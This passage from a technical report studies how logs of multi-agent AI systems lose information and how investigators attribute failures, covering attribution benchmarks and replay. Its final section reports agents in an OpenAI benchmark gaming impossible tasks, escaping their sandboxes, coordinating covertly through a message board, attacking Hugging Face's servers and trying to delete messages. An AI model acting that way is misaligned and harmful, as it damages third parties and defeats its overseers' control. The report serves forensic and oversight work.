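The storage log has two roots, records 1 and 6, and one turn, so the formula correctly gives one lost link. But in practice the worker received only a list of files, so it would not have had the session identifier either. A count by session would therefore find one root, as in a healthy run.

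| What happened in a one-turn session | Roots in the session | Does the count reveal a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The worker started a new trace but had the session identifier | 2 | Yes |
| The worker started a new trace without the session identifier | 1 | No |
| A tool call named the wrong parent | 1 | No |
| A tool call left no record | 1 | No |
| The worker correctly started a separate trace and linked it to the first | 2 | False alarm |

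Streaming can cause a trace to record the wrong parent for a tool call. A model's reply may take 30 seconds to arrive, but some gateways close the model call's span as soon as the reply begins. Tool calls made during those 30 seconds then appear beside the model call instead of beneath it, although the trace still has one root.

To find breaks like the worker's, an operator also has to check roots that have no session identifier. A post on tianpan.co suggests looking for tool calls without a parent and for roots that begin shortly after a user's request. The post also says that one query to a multi-agent system typically produces three to ten disconnected traces, but gives no data for that range.

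### What agents lose when they rewrite their history

Agents also lose information in a way that the web services at Alibaba and Meta do not. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness shortens the earlier text, often by asking a model to summarise it, which developers call compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) collects other researchers' measurements of what is lost in compaction and similar steps.

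They report that compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints, such as an instruction not to touch certain files, on a test suite called ConPACT. Extracting the constraints separately and pinning them in the prompt preserved most of them. In another study, agents solved as many programming tasks when old tool results were replaced with placeholders as when they were summarised, and at lower cost. Shah and Kathrotia take this as a sign that rewriting text loses constraints and shortening it does not. The placeholder study only weakly supports this, because it measured how many tasks were solved, not whether constraints survived.

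Compaction can mislead an investigator even when every record survives. Suppose the user told the coordinator to keep all signed contracts, and compaction dropped that sentence before the coordinator wrote B's instructions. The full transcript would still contain the sentence, so the coordinator would appear to have ignored it. Only the exact prompt for each model call, or a record of what each compaction removed, would show that the coordinator no longer had it.

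Shah and Kathrotia propose a record of each compaction that lists which identifiers and constraints survived and points to the full transcript. Ordinary code can check identifiers by matching text, but a summary may paraphrase a constraint, so checking constraints requires a model. An attacker who controls some of the text could try to mislead that model.

When an agent keeps notes between runs, its software periodically merges old notes, a step called memory consolidation, and may keep a claim but drop its source. For example, "a comment on a web page says old contracts can go" might become "old contracts can go", which a later agent could mistake for company policy. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this kind of fault in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each note with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

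Tests of an agent's memory may not detect the loss. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey based on 435 works, points out that consolidation can delete the exact identifier or date a later action needs but leave a summary that scores well on recall.

The log also has to last as long as the memory. If an operator deletes transcripts after 30 days but an agent keeps its notes for a year, most notes will eventually point to sources that no longer exist. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping any part of a transcript that contributed to a note for as long as the note survives.

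Rollback causes the third kind of loss. When a run goes wrong, a harness may remove the latest turns from the conversation and continue from an earlier point. This doesn't restore a deleted file or recall a sent email. If the harness also removes the turns from the log, the log no longer shows what caused the deletion or the email. Restoring a saved copy of the machine can recover local files, but it can't undo a request that another company has already processed. An audit log therefore has to keep the removed turns and mark them as rolled back.

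An abandoned turn can still influence the model after it is removed from the prompt. Servers that run models save intermediate calculations, known as the KV cache, to avoid processing the same text twice. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open-weight models in which cached calculations from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases (40%). Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps one session's cache across a rollback. A log of such a system could contain the exact text of every prompt and still omit something that affected the model's decision.

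### Missing approvals and timestamps in published runs

Researchers often publish transcripts of agents' runs, known as trajectories. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing trajectories through a temporal-logic monitor, a program that checks rules about the order or timing of events. For example, a rule might require an agent to have a person's approval before it deletes a customer's file. The trajectories rarely recorded approvals and never included timestamps.

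If a log doesn't record approvals, a monitor cannot distinguish a permitted deletion from a forbidden one. It can only flag every deletion as risky, as the rules in the study did. Missing timestamps cause a narrower problem. The order of entries in a single agent's transcript can still show which step came first, but it can't show whether an approval had expired or the order in which two concurrent agents acted.

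The study also tested records of where information came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged, because the check relied on text inside a tool's output. The harness keeps its own record of the calls it makes, so matching each tool result to its call closed this loophole.

These findings may not hold for companies' private logs. A benchmark often has no person to approve anything, and researchers may remove timestamps before publication because they don't need them. Some harnesses do record approvals. For example, Wang of TrueFoundry lists them among the events that the company's TrueForge harness emits.

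### Which links different systems record

An operator could try to fill these gaps by combining several tools, since research systems record different parts of the provenance graph. The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts them roughly as follows, here with the link each could add to the storage incident:

| Kind of system | Examples | What it tracks | Possible use in the storage incident |
|---|---|---|---|
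| Evidence attribution | ALCE | Which source supports a claim | Find the line behind B's claim that the contract was out of date |
| Observability | AgentOps, AgentTrace | Events during a run | Find B's call to the queue |
| Information-flow defence | CaMeL, Fides | Where untrusted data spreads | Check whether text from an outside file affected the deletion |
| Memory | MemGPT | What the agent stores, updates and retrieves | Check whether B used a note from an earlier run |

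Joining these records requires showing how they relate, as well as putting them in one database. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a decision from anything that influenced it. For example, a false note can cause an agent to delete a file, but it doesn't justify the deletion. If the graph used the same type of link for both relationships, an investigator might mistake the note for a justification. Their survey therefore defines nine types of link.

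Wang and colleagues find that few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as safety checks and debugging. None of the benchmarks they catalogue tests the whole chain of provenance, so a developer would have no standard way to show that a system's provenance is complete. They found works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some systems. They also advise more caution about their conclusions on observability and runtime enforcement, because much of the work in those areas is not yet peer-reviewed.

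### Logs in the harness, the gateway and the operating system

The place where a program writes its log also limits what the log can contain:

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, model replies, tool calls and approvals | What a script or queued job does after the harness hands it over |
| Gateway | Model and tool requests that pass through it | Local tools, planning steps and requests that take another route |
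| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made on that machine | Instructions, reasons, which agent a shared tool was working for, and actions on other companies' machines |

The harness's log is the most useful for explaining why an agent acted, but it is also the easiest to bypass. In the storage incident, the worker deleted the contract without going through the harness.

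A gateway can provide a more uniform log because one program handles requests from many agents. Red Hat, for example, says that its MCP gateway's records show which tools agents called and which servers ran them. Wang cautions that a gateway's log omits planning and local tool calls, which never reach the gateway. A gateway in front of the file tool could have recorded the deletion, but it would have attributed the deletion to the worker unless the job carried B's context.

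Operating-system logs are the best check on what happened on a machine, whichever program the agent used. Shah and Kathrotia consider actions through unlogged channels and attacks that flood the log with events to be unsolved problems for harness logs. An operating-system log would catch many of the unlogged actions, but the auditing experiments showed that it can also lose records under heavy load, so a flood of events could damage both logs at once.

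None of these specifications, bug fixes or surveys gives a measured coverage rate for deployed agents. An operator could estimate one by comparing the harness logs with another system's log. If a file server recorded 200 deletions by agents' accounts in a week and the harness logs had matching records for 150, coverage of deletions would be 75%, assuming the file server missed none. Investigators could then use the file server's log to identify the programs that made the other 50.

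## Experiments on attributing a failure to an agent and a step

Attributing an effect, such as the deletion of a contract, means establishing which account called the file tool, which agent run was using that account, which step or input caused the agent to act, and whose authority the action carried. The answers rest on different records, so an investigator may have one without the others.

Suppose the company has repaired its harness. Jobs now carry their context, and every agent has its own account, which the worker uses for that agent's jobs. Two users have each asked for a clean-up that morning, and each request started a coordinator and three sub-agents. Only sub-agents can queue jobs, and each of the six made four model calls. The log keeps links and times but no text. The table shows how many candidates remain as three pieces of evidence disappear, one after another:

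| State of the log | Accounts | Agent runs | Steps | Users whose authority it carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the queue record | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Also without sub-agent B's link to its coordinator | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Also without separate accounts for each agent | 1 | 6 | 24 | 2 |

Without the queue record, the worker's record points to a missing parent. The account still identifies B, but any of B's four model calls could have produced the job. If B's link to its coordinator is also missing, B's work appears as a separate trace, and either user's request could have started it. If the agents also share one account, the job could have come from any of the six sub-agents and any of their 24 model calls.

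The damage from each loss depends on what else survives. If only the separate accounts were lost, the links would still lead from the deletion to B. But nothing else in the logs connects B to its coordinator, so losing that link alone would leave two users as candidates.

Even the complete log doesn't show which of the files B had read influenced that step, or whether the user who asked for a clean-up could authorise the deletion of a customer's contract. A recorded approval may not show whether the deletion was authorised either. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times, with a new single-use token each time. The log therefore has to record how often the agent has used each approval.

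### Who&When

Attribution benchmarks test whether an analyst can find the agent and the step responsible for a failure, but not the account or the authority. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, which has become a common test for new methods. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single task, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

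Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion. The correct answer is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts identified it from the logs, without correcting the step and running the system again.

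The team tested three ways of using a language model as the analyst. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log held the mistake. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, later ran the same three methods on newer models, alongside their own:

| Method | Agent, 2025 (GPT-4o) | Step, 2025 (GPT-4o) | Agent, 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Step, 2026 (GLM-5.2) |
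|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | | |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | | | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The best 2025 scores, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, came from different methods, and 14.2% was barely better than guessing. The 2025 columns give the hand-built system's 58 logs as much weight as the other 126 combined. Weighting every log equally, as the 2026 columns do, would raise 14.2% to about 16.5%, so the change in weighting does not fully explain the improvement since then.

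DeFA's advantage comes from working out which steps depended on which. It uses a language model to link each step to the earlier content it used, then follows those links between suspicious steps and the failure. In one Who&When task, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA correctly attributed the failure to step 16, where the comparison left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the ranking from step 12.

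The log contained every fact needed to find that mistake. An analyst who blamed step 12 or step 19 would be making an analytical error that more records would not prevent.

Longer logs are harder to analyse. In the original tests, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy at identifying the right step in logs of 93 to 130 steps. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to represent steps for attribution, found the right step in 45.43% of the logs from algorithm-generated systems, which have at most ten steps, and in 33.33% of the longer logs from the hand-built system. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reported an average of 34.11% on its own set of long agent runs, the highest of the methods it compared.

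A lead of a few points means little on a benchmark this small. *CatchBench* (2026), which used the 126 algorithm-generated logs, placed its top-scoring judge in a band of eight judges with similar scores.

### When the benchmark's answer is open to dispute

Some of the remaining errors on Who&When come from missing data. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures, because the logs record what agents wrote but not everything they had read. DeFA chose the wrong step in 47.3% of cases. If the share of ambiguous logs is 21% and DeFA failed on all of them, more than half of its errors would still come from faulty analysis rather than missing data.

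Other errors come from disagreement about what makes a step responsible. In the storage incident, Who&When's rule would probably select sub-agent B's call to the queue, because correcting it would have saved the contract. Chen and colleagues use a different rule in their benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and still can, they assign the failure to the point where that agent fails to catch it. Their rule would select the coordinator if its job included acting on warnings. Two investigators who agree on every event could therefore name different agents.

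Scores can also be misleadingly high when the correct step is usually in the same position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined runs in which agents often failed by omitting something. In one set of retail tasks, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the log, was right 96% of the time. A method's accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with that of such a rule.

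Scores are much higher when researchers insert the mistake themselves. Who&When Pro, a larger successor, has 12,326 labels from runs with one injected error each. On 300 of its text logs, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for reading the whole log at once. Injection makes the label more certain, but it can also reveal where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the eight text systems, the recorded reasoning stops at the injected error, so an analyst could find the step without understanding the mistake.

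Agent accuracy can also overstate how well a method locates a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because the same agent acts many times. An operator deciding which agent to suspend might not need to know the step, but fixing the fault usually requires it.

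Both Who&When and TraceElephant assume that exactly one agent acts at a time, and the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error depends on this. If two sub-agents make decisive mistakes concurrently, neither mistake happened before the other in Lamport's sense, so the rule cannot select one. The benchmarks also supply the order of steps, which an investigator of concurrent agents may first have to reconstruct. Scores on these benchmarks therefore probably overstate how accurately failures can be attributed in concurrent systems.

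### TRAIL

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used logs closer to what a company's monitoring software would collect. The benchmark has 148 OpenTelemetry traces with 1,987 spans, from agents that did research (GAIA tasks) or repaired software (SWE-bench tasks). Annotators marked 841 errors in 575 of the spans. The main score, joint accuracy, requires a method to identify both the span and the type of error.

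| Analyst | Research tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole trace (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, judging spans separately (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best original score, about 11% over both sets of tasks. The 2026 results come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor Deepchecks. Their system scores each model call and tool call separately, then checks each agent's calls together for patterns such as needless repetition. Both 2026 tests used the same log and model, so the low scores for reading the whole trace were mostly a failure of analysis. Length was part of the problem, since the software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by one model's count, and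 22.6% of them were too long for GPT-5.4 to read at once.

The newer scores still overstate how much an investigator would find. Madvil and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of reported errors that match a label, so errors the system misses do not lower the score. TRAIL also does not test whether a system can attribute a failure to a particular error, because its labels rate the impact of each error (5.7 per trace on average) but do not identify the one that decided the outcome.

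### What happens when the log loses fields

To measure the cost of missing data, an experimenter has to keep the failures and the analyst the same and change only the log. Chen and colleagues did this with TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They recorded every request to the model, every reply and every tool interaction, then withheld some of this from a language model that could search the log:

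| What the analyst could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata, such as the agents' configuration and the system's design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Removing both inputs and metadata from the log lowered accuracy by 12 points on agents and 13 on steps. The loss matters more for steps, where accuracy fell from 30% to 17%, a drop of over two-fifths. The paper's headline improvement of 76% is the same difference measured as a rise from 17%. Missing inputs did more harm than missing metadata, because the analyst can't tell from outputs alone whether an agent misread its information or received bad information. Even with the full log, the analyst chose the wrong step 70% of the time. A better analyst might gain more from the full log than this one did.

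Shah and Kathrotia tested a broader change in what the harness records. They built 240 multi-step runs, of which 120 were normal and 120 had a fault. There were 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault:

- a planted instruction with a forged source;
- a user's constraint lost in compaction;
- a stored note that gained more authority than its source had;
- an approval reused after a rollback;
- a rollback that left old calculations in the model server's cache;
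- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or used tainted data.

Their own scheme writes a record whenever the harness moves information, for example from a web page into a prompt or from a coordinator to a sub-agent. Each record lists what went in and what came out, where it came from, who was responsible, and which approval applied. To find the cause of a fault, an analyst follows these records backwards. They compared this scheme with two ordinary kinds of log:

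| Logging scheme | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Exact step found in faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans for generative AI | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Ordinary code missed ten faulty runs, all with paraphrased constraints. Adding checks by a model caught eight of them.

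The team then removed groups of fields from the full records. Accuracy in identifying the step responsible for a failure fell to 48.3% without the fields that trace each piece of information to its source, to 65.0% without those for approvals and cache state, and to 83.3% without those that show what a rewrite changed. The source-tracing fields were therefore the most useful part of the log in this test, and they would also be the most useful for finding which file led sub-agent B to queue the contract.

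These records took little time to write and little space to store. Across 20,000 operations, the median delay was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, compaction. A record averaged 524 bytes. The delays exclude checks that need a model, which would take far longer.

The 98.3% figure is unlikely to carry over to real incidents. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur at the transfers their records cover, so the experiment favours their scheme over logs designed for other purposes. The experiment shows that an analyst needs certain fields to trace certain faults, but it doesn't measure how often those faults occur or how many others the records would miss. Shah and Kathrotia say the scheme still needs testing on live workloads.

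Both experiments remove fields, but concurrent systems also lose whole records and mix up their order. A similar test could delete 1%, 5% and 10% of TraceElephant's records, first at random and then in bursts, and measure attribution each time. Another could shuffle the steps of different agents, while keeping each agent's own steps in order, to show how much an analyst depends on the benchmark's order.

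### What a replay can establish

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a log doesn't record. An investigator can test this by counterfactual replay, which means restoring the system to the moment before a step, changing one thing and letting the agents continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should support the claim with counterfactual replay or with a method validated against it.

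One replay proves little, because a model's output is usually partly random. Suppose an investigator replays sub-agent B 100 times with the misleading file listing in its prompt, and B queues the contract for deletion 60 times. If the investigator then replays B once without the listing and B doesn't queue the contract, that is only weak evidence that the listing was the cause, because B also didn't queue it in 40 of the replays with the listing.

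Repeating both versions gives a much stronger result. Suppose that B queues the contract in only 10 of 100 runs without the listing. Imagine pairing each run that has the listing with a run that lacks it but makes the same random draws. At most 10 of the 60 deletions would then have happened anyway, so the listing made the difference in at least

(60 − 10) / 60 ≈ 83%

of them. If the replays match the original conditions and the measured rates are accurate, there is at least an 83% chance that the original deletion depended on the listing. The investigator still can't be certain, because the random draws behind the original run are usually lost.

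Matching the original conditions is difficult when other agents have changed the environment. If the investigator ran the replay in the company's current storage, there would be no contract to delete. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services among the things a text log cannot restore. The investigator needs a snapshot of the files from 10:00:09 and must also decide what the other agents do during the replay. If they repeat their recorded actions, they can't react to anything B does differently. If they run afresh, their new actions, rather than the listing, may change the outcome.

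Even an exact copy of the files may not be enough to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program in place of a model. They gave the restored copies the same random seed as the live run, but the copies diverged from it in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position made all 24 match.

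Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed this fault, because the five copies of each state always agreed, and so would comparing final scores, which never differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend first replaying an unedited run and reporting how often it matches the original. They found no such measurement reported for any of the existing replay methods they reviewed. An exact match may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers, in which case the investigator would have to compare the spread of outcomes over many runs.

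Replay can also miss a cause outside the prompt. Suppose another agent had wrongly moved the contract into a folder of expired documents. If the investigator corrected B's prompt but left the contract in that folder, B might queue it again, and the replay would seem to show that the earlier mistake was not the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test of coding agents that had to fix several bugs in turn. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each began with a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they started from the results of earlier work.

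In another cited experiment, researchers presented models with the same false claims either as the model's own thoughts or as messages from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected a claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on its apparent source. A log that keeps the text of a prompt but not the source of each part could therefore omit the reason an agent believed something.

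Replay methods handle randomness in different ways. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times and measures the change in the range of outcomes, though its validation used only synthetic examples. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and holds the step responsible if any of them turns failure into success. This rule needs a comparison with unedited replays, because if later steps are random and an unedited run succeeds 20% of the time, five attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success even if the step was harmless. *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this problem by using a deterministic environment and storing every observation, which is practical for a benchmark but rarely for a live system.

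Letting an analyst rerun steps and test its hypotheses has so far produced a modest measured benefit. When Chen and colleagues did this, accuracy at identifying the step responsible for a failure rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and accuracy at identifying the agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

Replay can still narrow down which files influenced an agent. To find which of 40 files influenced sub-agent B, an investigator could remove half of them, see whether the deletion rate falls, and repeat the test on whichever half had the influence. If one file was responsible, six rounds would be enough, or about 600 replays at 100 per round. This method fails if two files each described the contract as out of date, because removing either one might change nothing. The investigator would then have to remove files in combination. *Causal Agent Replay* does this for steps and divides responsibility among them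 according to how the outcome changes across different combinations.

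## Incident reports and how much of the record investigators recovered

After a real incident, investigators first have to find out how much of the log they have, whereas an attribution benchmark gives the analyst a log and has a correct answer to compare the result with. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. More than one organisation kept records of the attack, so investigators could compare them.

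To run ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a program, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some tasks were impossible, and many agents given one looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, the internal store from which they installed software, and they also found a way through it to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers from 11 July until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the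 break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

### Three records of the same attack

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't query OpenAI's systems themselves, so they worked from data that OpenAI extracted. Hugging Face kept its own log.

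| Record | Size | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, which make up more than 70,000 messages and files | What agents wrote to one another | A verified author for each message |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 agent runs | Reasoning, tool calls and results | The time of each action |
| Hugging Face's log | 17,613 actions | What the attackers did | Which agent run acted, and on what instructions |

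Most of the board's entries were fragments of files, which agents had split up because each entry could hold only a little text. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them. The other 23% had missing or damaged pieces, so the board shows that an agent shared something but doesn't preserve all of it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. The company followed it on 27 July with a technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company's interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total and groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters. The replay starts at 02:28 on 9 July with agents in a third party's sandbox, two days before they ran any commands on Hugging Face's own servers. People may therefore differ on whether the attack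 started on 9 July or 11 July while agreeing about every event.

A summary of the technical report, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, breaks the total down by day: 3,779 actions on 9 July, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. Traffic on the message board also peaked on 11 July. The two records, which come from different companies, agree on when the attack was busiest, but both could still be missing a large share of the actions. Testing completeness therefore requires comparing individual events.

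Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reports that most of the 17,613 actions failed. Even a complete log of this attack would therefore consist mainly of failed actions, and an investigator would have to find the few that succeeded.

### Sampling messages to test the transcripts

An agent run, or a script it started, wrote each message on the board. Investigators can estimate how much of the posting activity their transcripts cover by picking messages at random and checking what share of them they can match to the action that wrote them. Any measurement of coverage needs a second count of events, and the messages provide one. Artifactory stored the messages and other software stored the transcripts, so whatever destroys part of a transcript usually leaves the message intact.

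Wijk and colleagues first ran this test on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found the writers of only 3. OpenAI searched again for the same 15 and found 6. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack. After these results, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts for the third visit. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval that each sample size implies:

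| Transcripts | Messages sampled | Traced | Range consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| First 285 | The same 15, after a more detailed search | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| First 285 | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final 1,300 | 100 of all kinds | 93 (93%) | 86% to 97% |

Investigators traced 3 of 15 messages to the transcripts. This was enough to show that the transcripts were missing a lot, but 15 messages were too few to show how much. The transcripts might have covered anywhere from a twentieth to nearly half of the attack's messages.

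The change from 3 to 6 has nothing to do with sample size, because the messages and the transcripts were the same both times. Three of the writers had been in the data all along and the first search missed them. The test measures two things multiplied together:

share traced = share of writers in the data × share of those that the search finds

The first search found at most half of the writers present. OpenAI estimated the first set's coverage at roughly 30%, above the 25% it had traced, to allow for writers its search had missed. A search can make a record look less complete than it is by missing matches, or more complete by accepting wrong ones.

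For the final test, an AI agent searched every transcript and tried again when it failed. It found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages. For most of the rest it found a likely writer but no action:

- three messages dated from after the writer's transcript had ended;
- two fell in a period that a reset had erased from the transcript;
- one had a likely writer, but the action was missing for no known reason;
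- one probably came from a script that an agent had left running;
- one had no identifiable writer.

Together with the 93, these add up to 101. The text of the report gives the number of messages with a known writer but no known action as six, while this list has seven, so one of the figures is presumably off by one.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts hold a bit over 90% of it. The gap matters for attribution because an investigator could usually establish which run wrote a message, but in a few of those cases the reasoning behind it was gone. The transcript figure fits the sample well. The activity figure is a reasonable best estimate, but 99 of the 100 sampled messages had a known writer, and that result can't rule out a true share slightly below 95%.

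The missing transcripts had caused mistakes as well as uncertainty. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues thought the word "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was a stage in some large project. With the fuller set, they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to a key coordinator that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

### What a comparison of two records cannot find

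An action missing from both records can't lower the score. Suppose agents took 1,000 relevant actions. Runs that used the board took 800 of them, and the transcripts hold 93% of those, or 744. The other 200 came from runs that communicated elsewhere and whose transcripts nobody collected. Sampling the board would still give a score of 93%, although the transcripts hold only 74% of all the actions.

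This is a real possibility here because OpenAI chose the final transcripts by searching for the board's name, which would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the main board. About 100 transcripts from the first set, which was chosen by signs of intrusion, are not in the second, so the two searches selected somewhat different runs.

Agents also communicated outside the main board. An earlier board inside Artifactory was active about five hours before the main one, and some agents exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages within Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found that plausible but did not check it carefully, and their own scans suggest that only a small minority of messages went elsewhere. Their scan for other channels missed one, which turned up in a separate scan for deleted messages.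 OpenAI says in its technical report that on 20 July it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used as message boards. Some of those may date from after 13 July, when the period Wijk and colleagues studied ended.

Hugging Face's log could have served as a third record. Investigators could have drawn 100 of its 17,613 actions at random and looked for the run behind each, a test that doesn't depend on the board. It would have caught agents that took part in the attack but never posted a message. It would still have missed anything that left no trace at Hugging Face, such as agents reading stolen data that others had copied elsewhere.

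Investigators can also check the board against the transcripts to see whether it lost messages. Wijk and colleagues listed the important messages that transcripts showed agents writing or reading. The list had about 110,000 messages, far more than the board held. They think most of the excess is posts that failed, for instance because they were too long, and that some are duplicates. This comparison can't distinguish a post that never arrived from one that somebody deleted, unless the transcript includes the server's reply.

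Investigators searched for deletions and found attempts by agents to delete or edit messages, but found none that succeeded. They can't rule out that some did, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran Artifactory by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

### Reconstructing when each action happened

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover them with the time and computing power available. Some agents had been running for days, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each step took place.

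The investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 20 and 10:10 at step 40, they would assign 10:05 to step 30. These estimates can be wrong when one step takes much longer than the others. If step 21 was a nine-minute program run, step 30 actually happened at about 10:09.

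The investigators tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from the neighbouring times, and they repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, 90% of errors were under about a minute, 99.8% were under five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this test mostly covers stretches where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. The reconstructed times were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions at which the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments.

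Errors of that size hardly affect a daily chart of the attack, but they do affect any claim about which of two agents acted first. If each time could be wrong by a minute, two actions must be more than two minutes apart for their order to be certain. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or more than six a minute. One event seemed to have happened before the board existed. Wijk and colleagues suspect a bad time estimate, a transcript in the wrong order or a misclassified event.

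Investigators can solve part of this problem using the messages between agents. If one agent's transcript shows it reading another agent's message, the other agent must have written it before then, whatever the estimated times are. This is Lamport's "happens before" relation, recovered from the text. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing messages to their writers and readers, which amounts to rebuilding the links that context propagation would have recorded.

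Even when the order of two events is known, it may not be clear whether one influenced the other. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and announced it on the board. About five hours later a second agent did the same. Wijk and colleagues believe that the second agent arrived at the idea independently, because its reasoning described a problem with the crowded board and proposed the folder as a new convention. The times alone would have suggested that it copied the first. A later agent's reasoning shows it looking at an existing mailbox and copying the pattern. The evidence in both cases is the model's own account of itself, which is the weakest of the three kinds of causal link described at the start, but without the transcripts there would have been no evidence.

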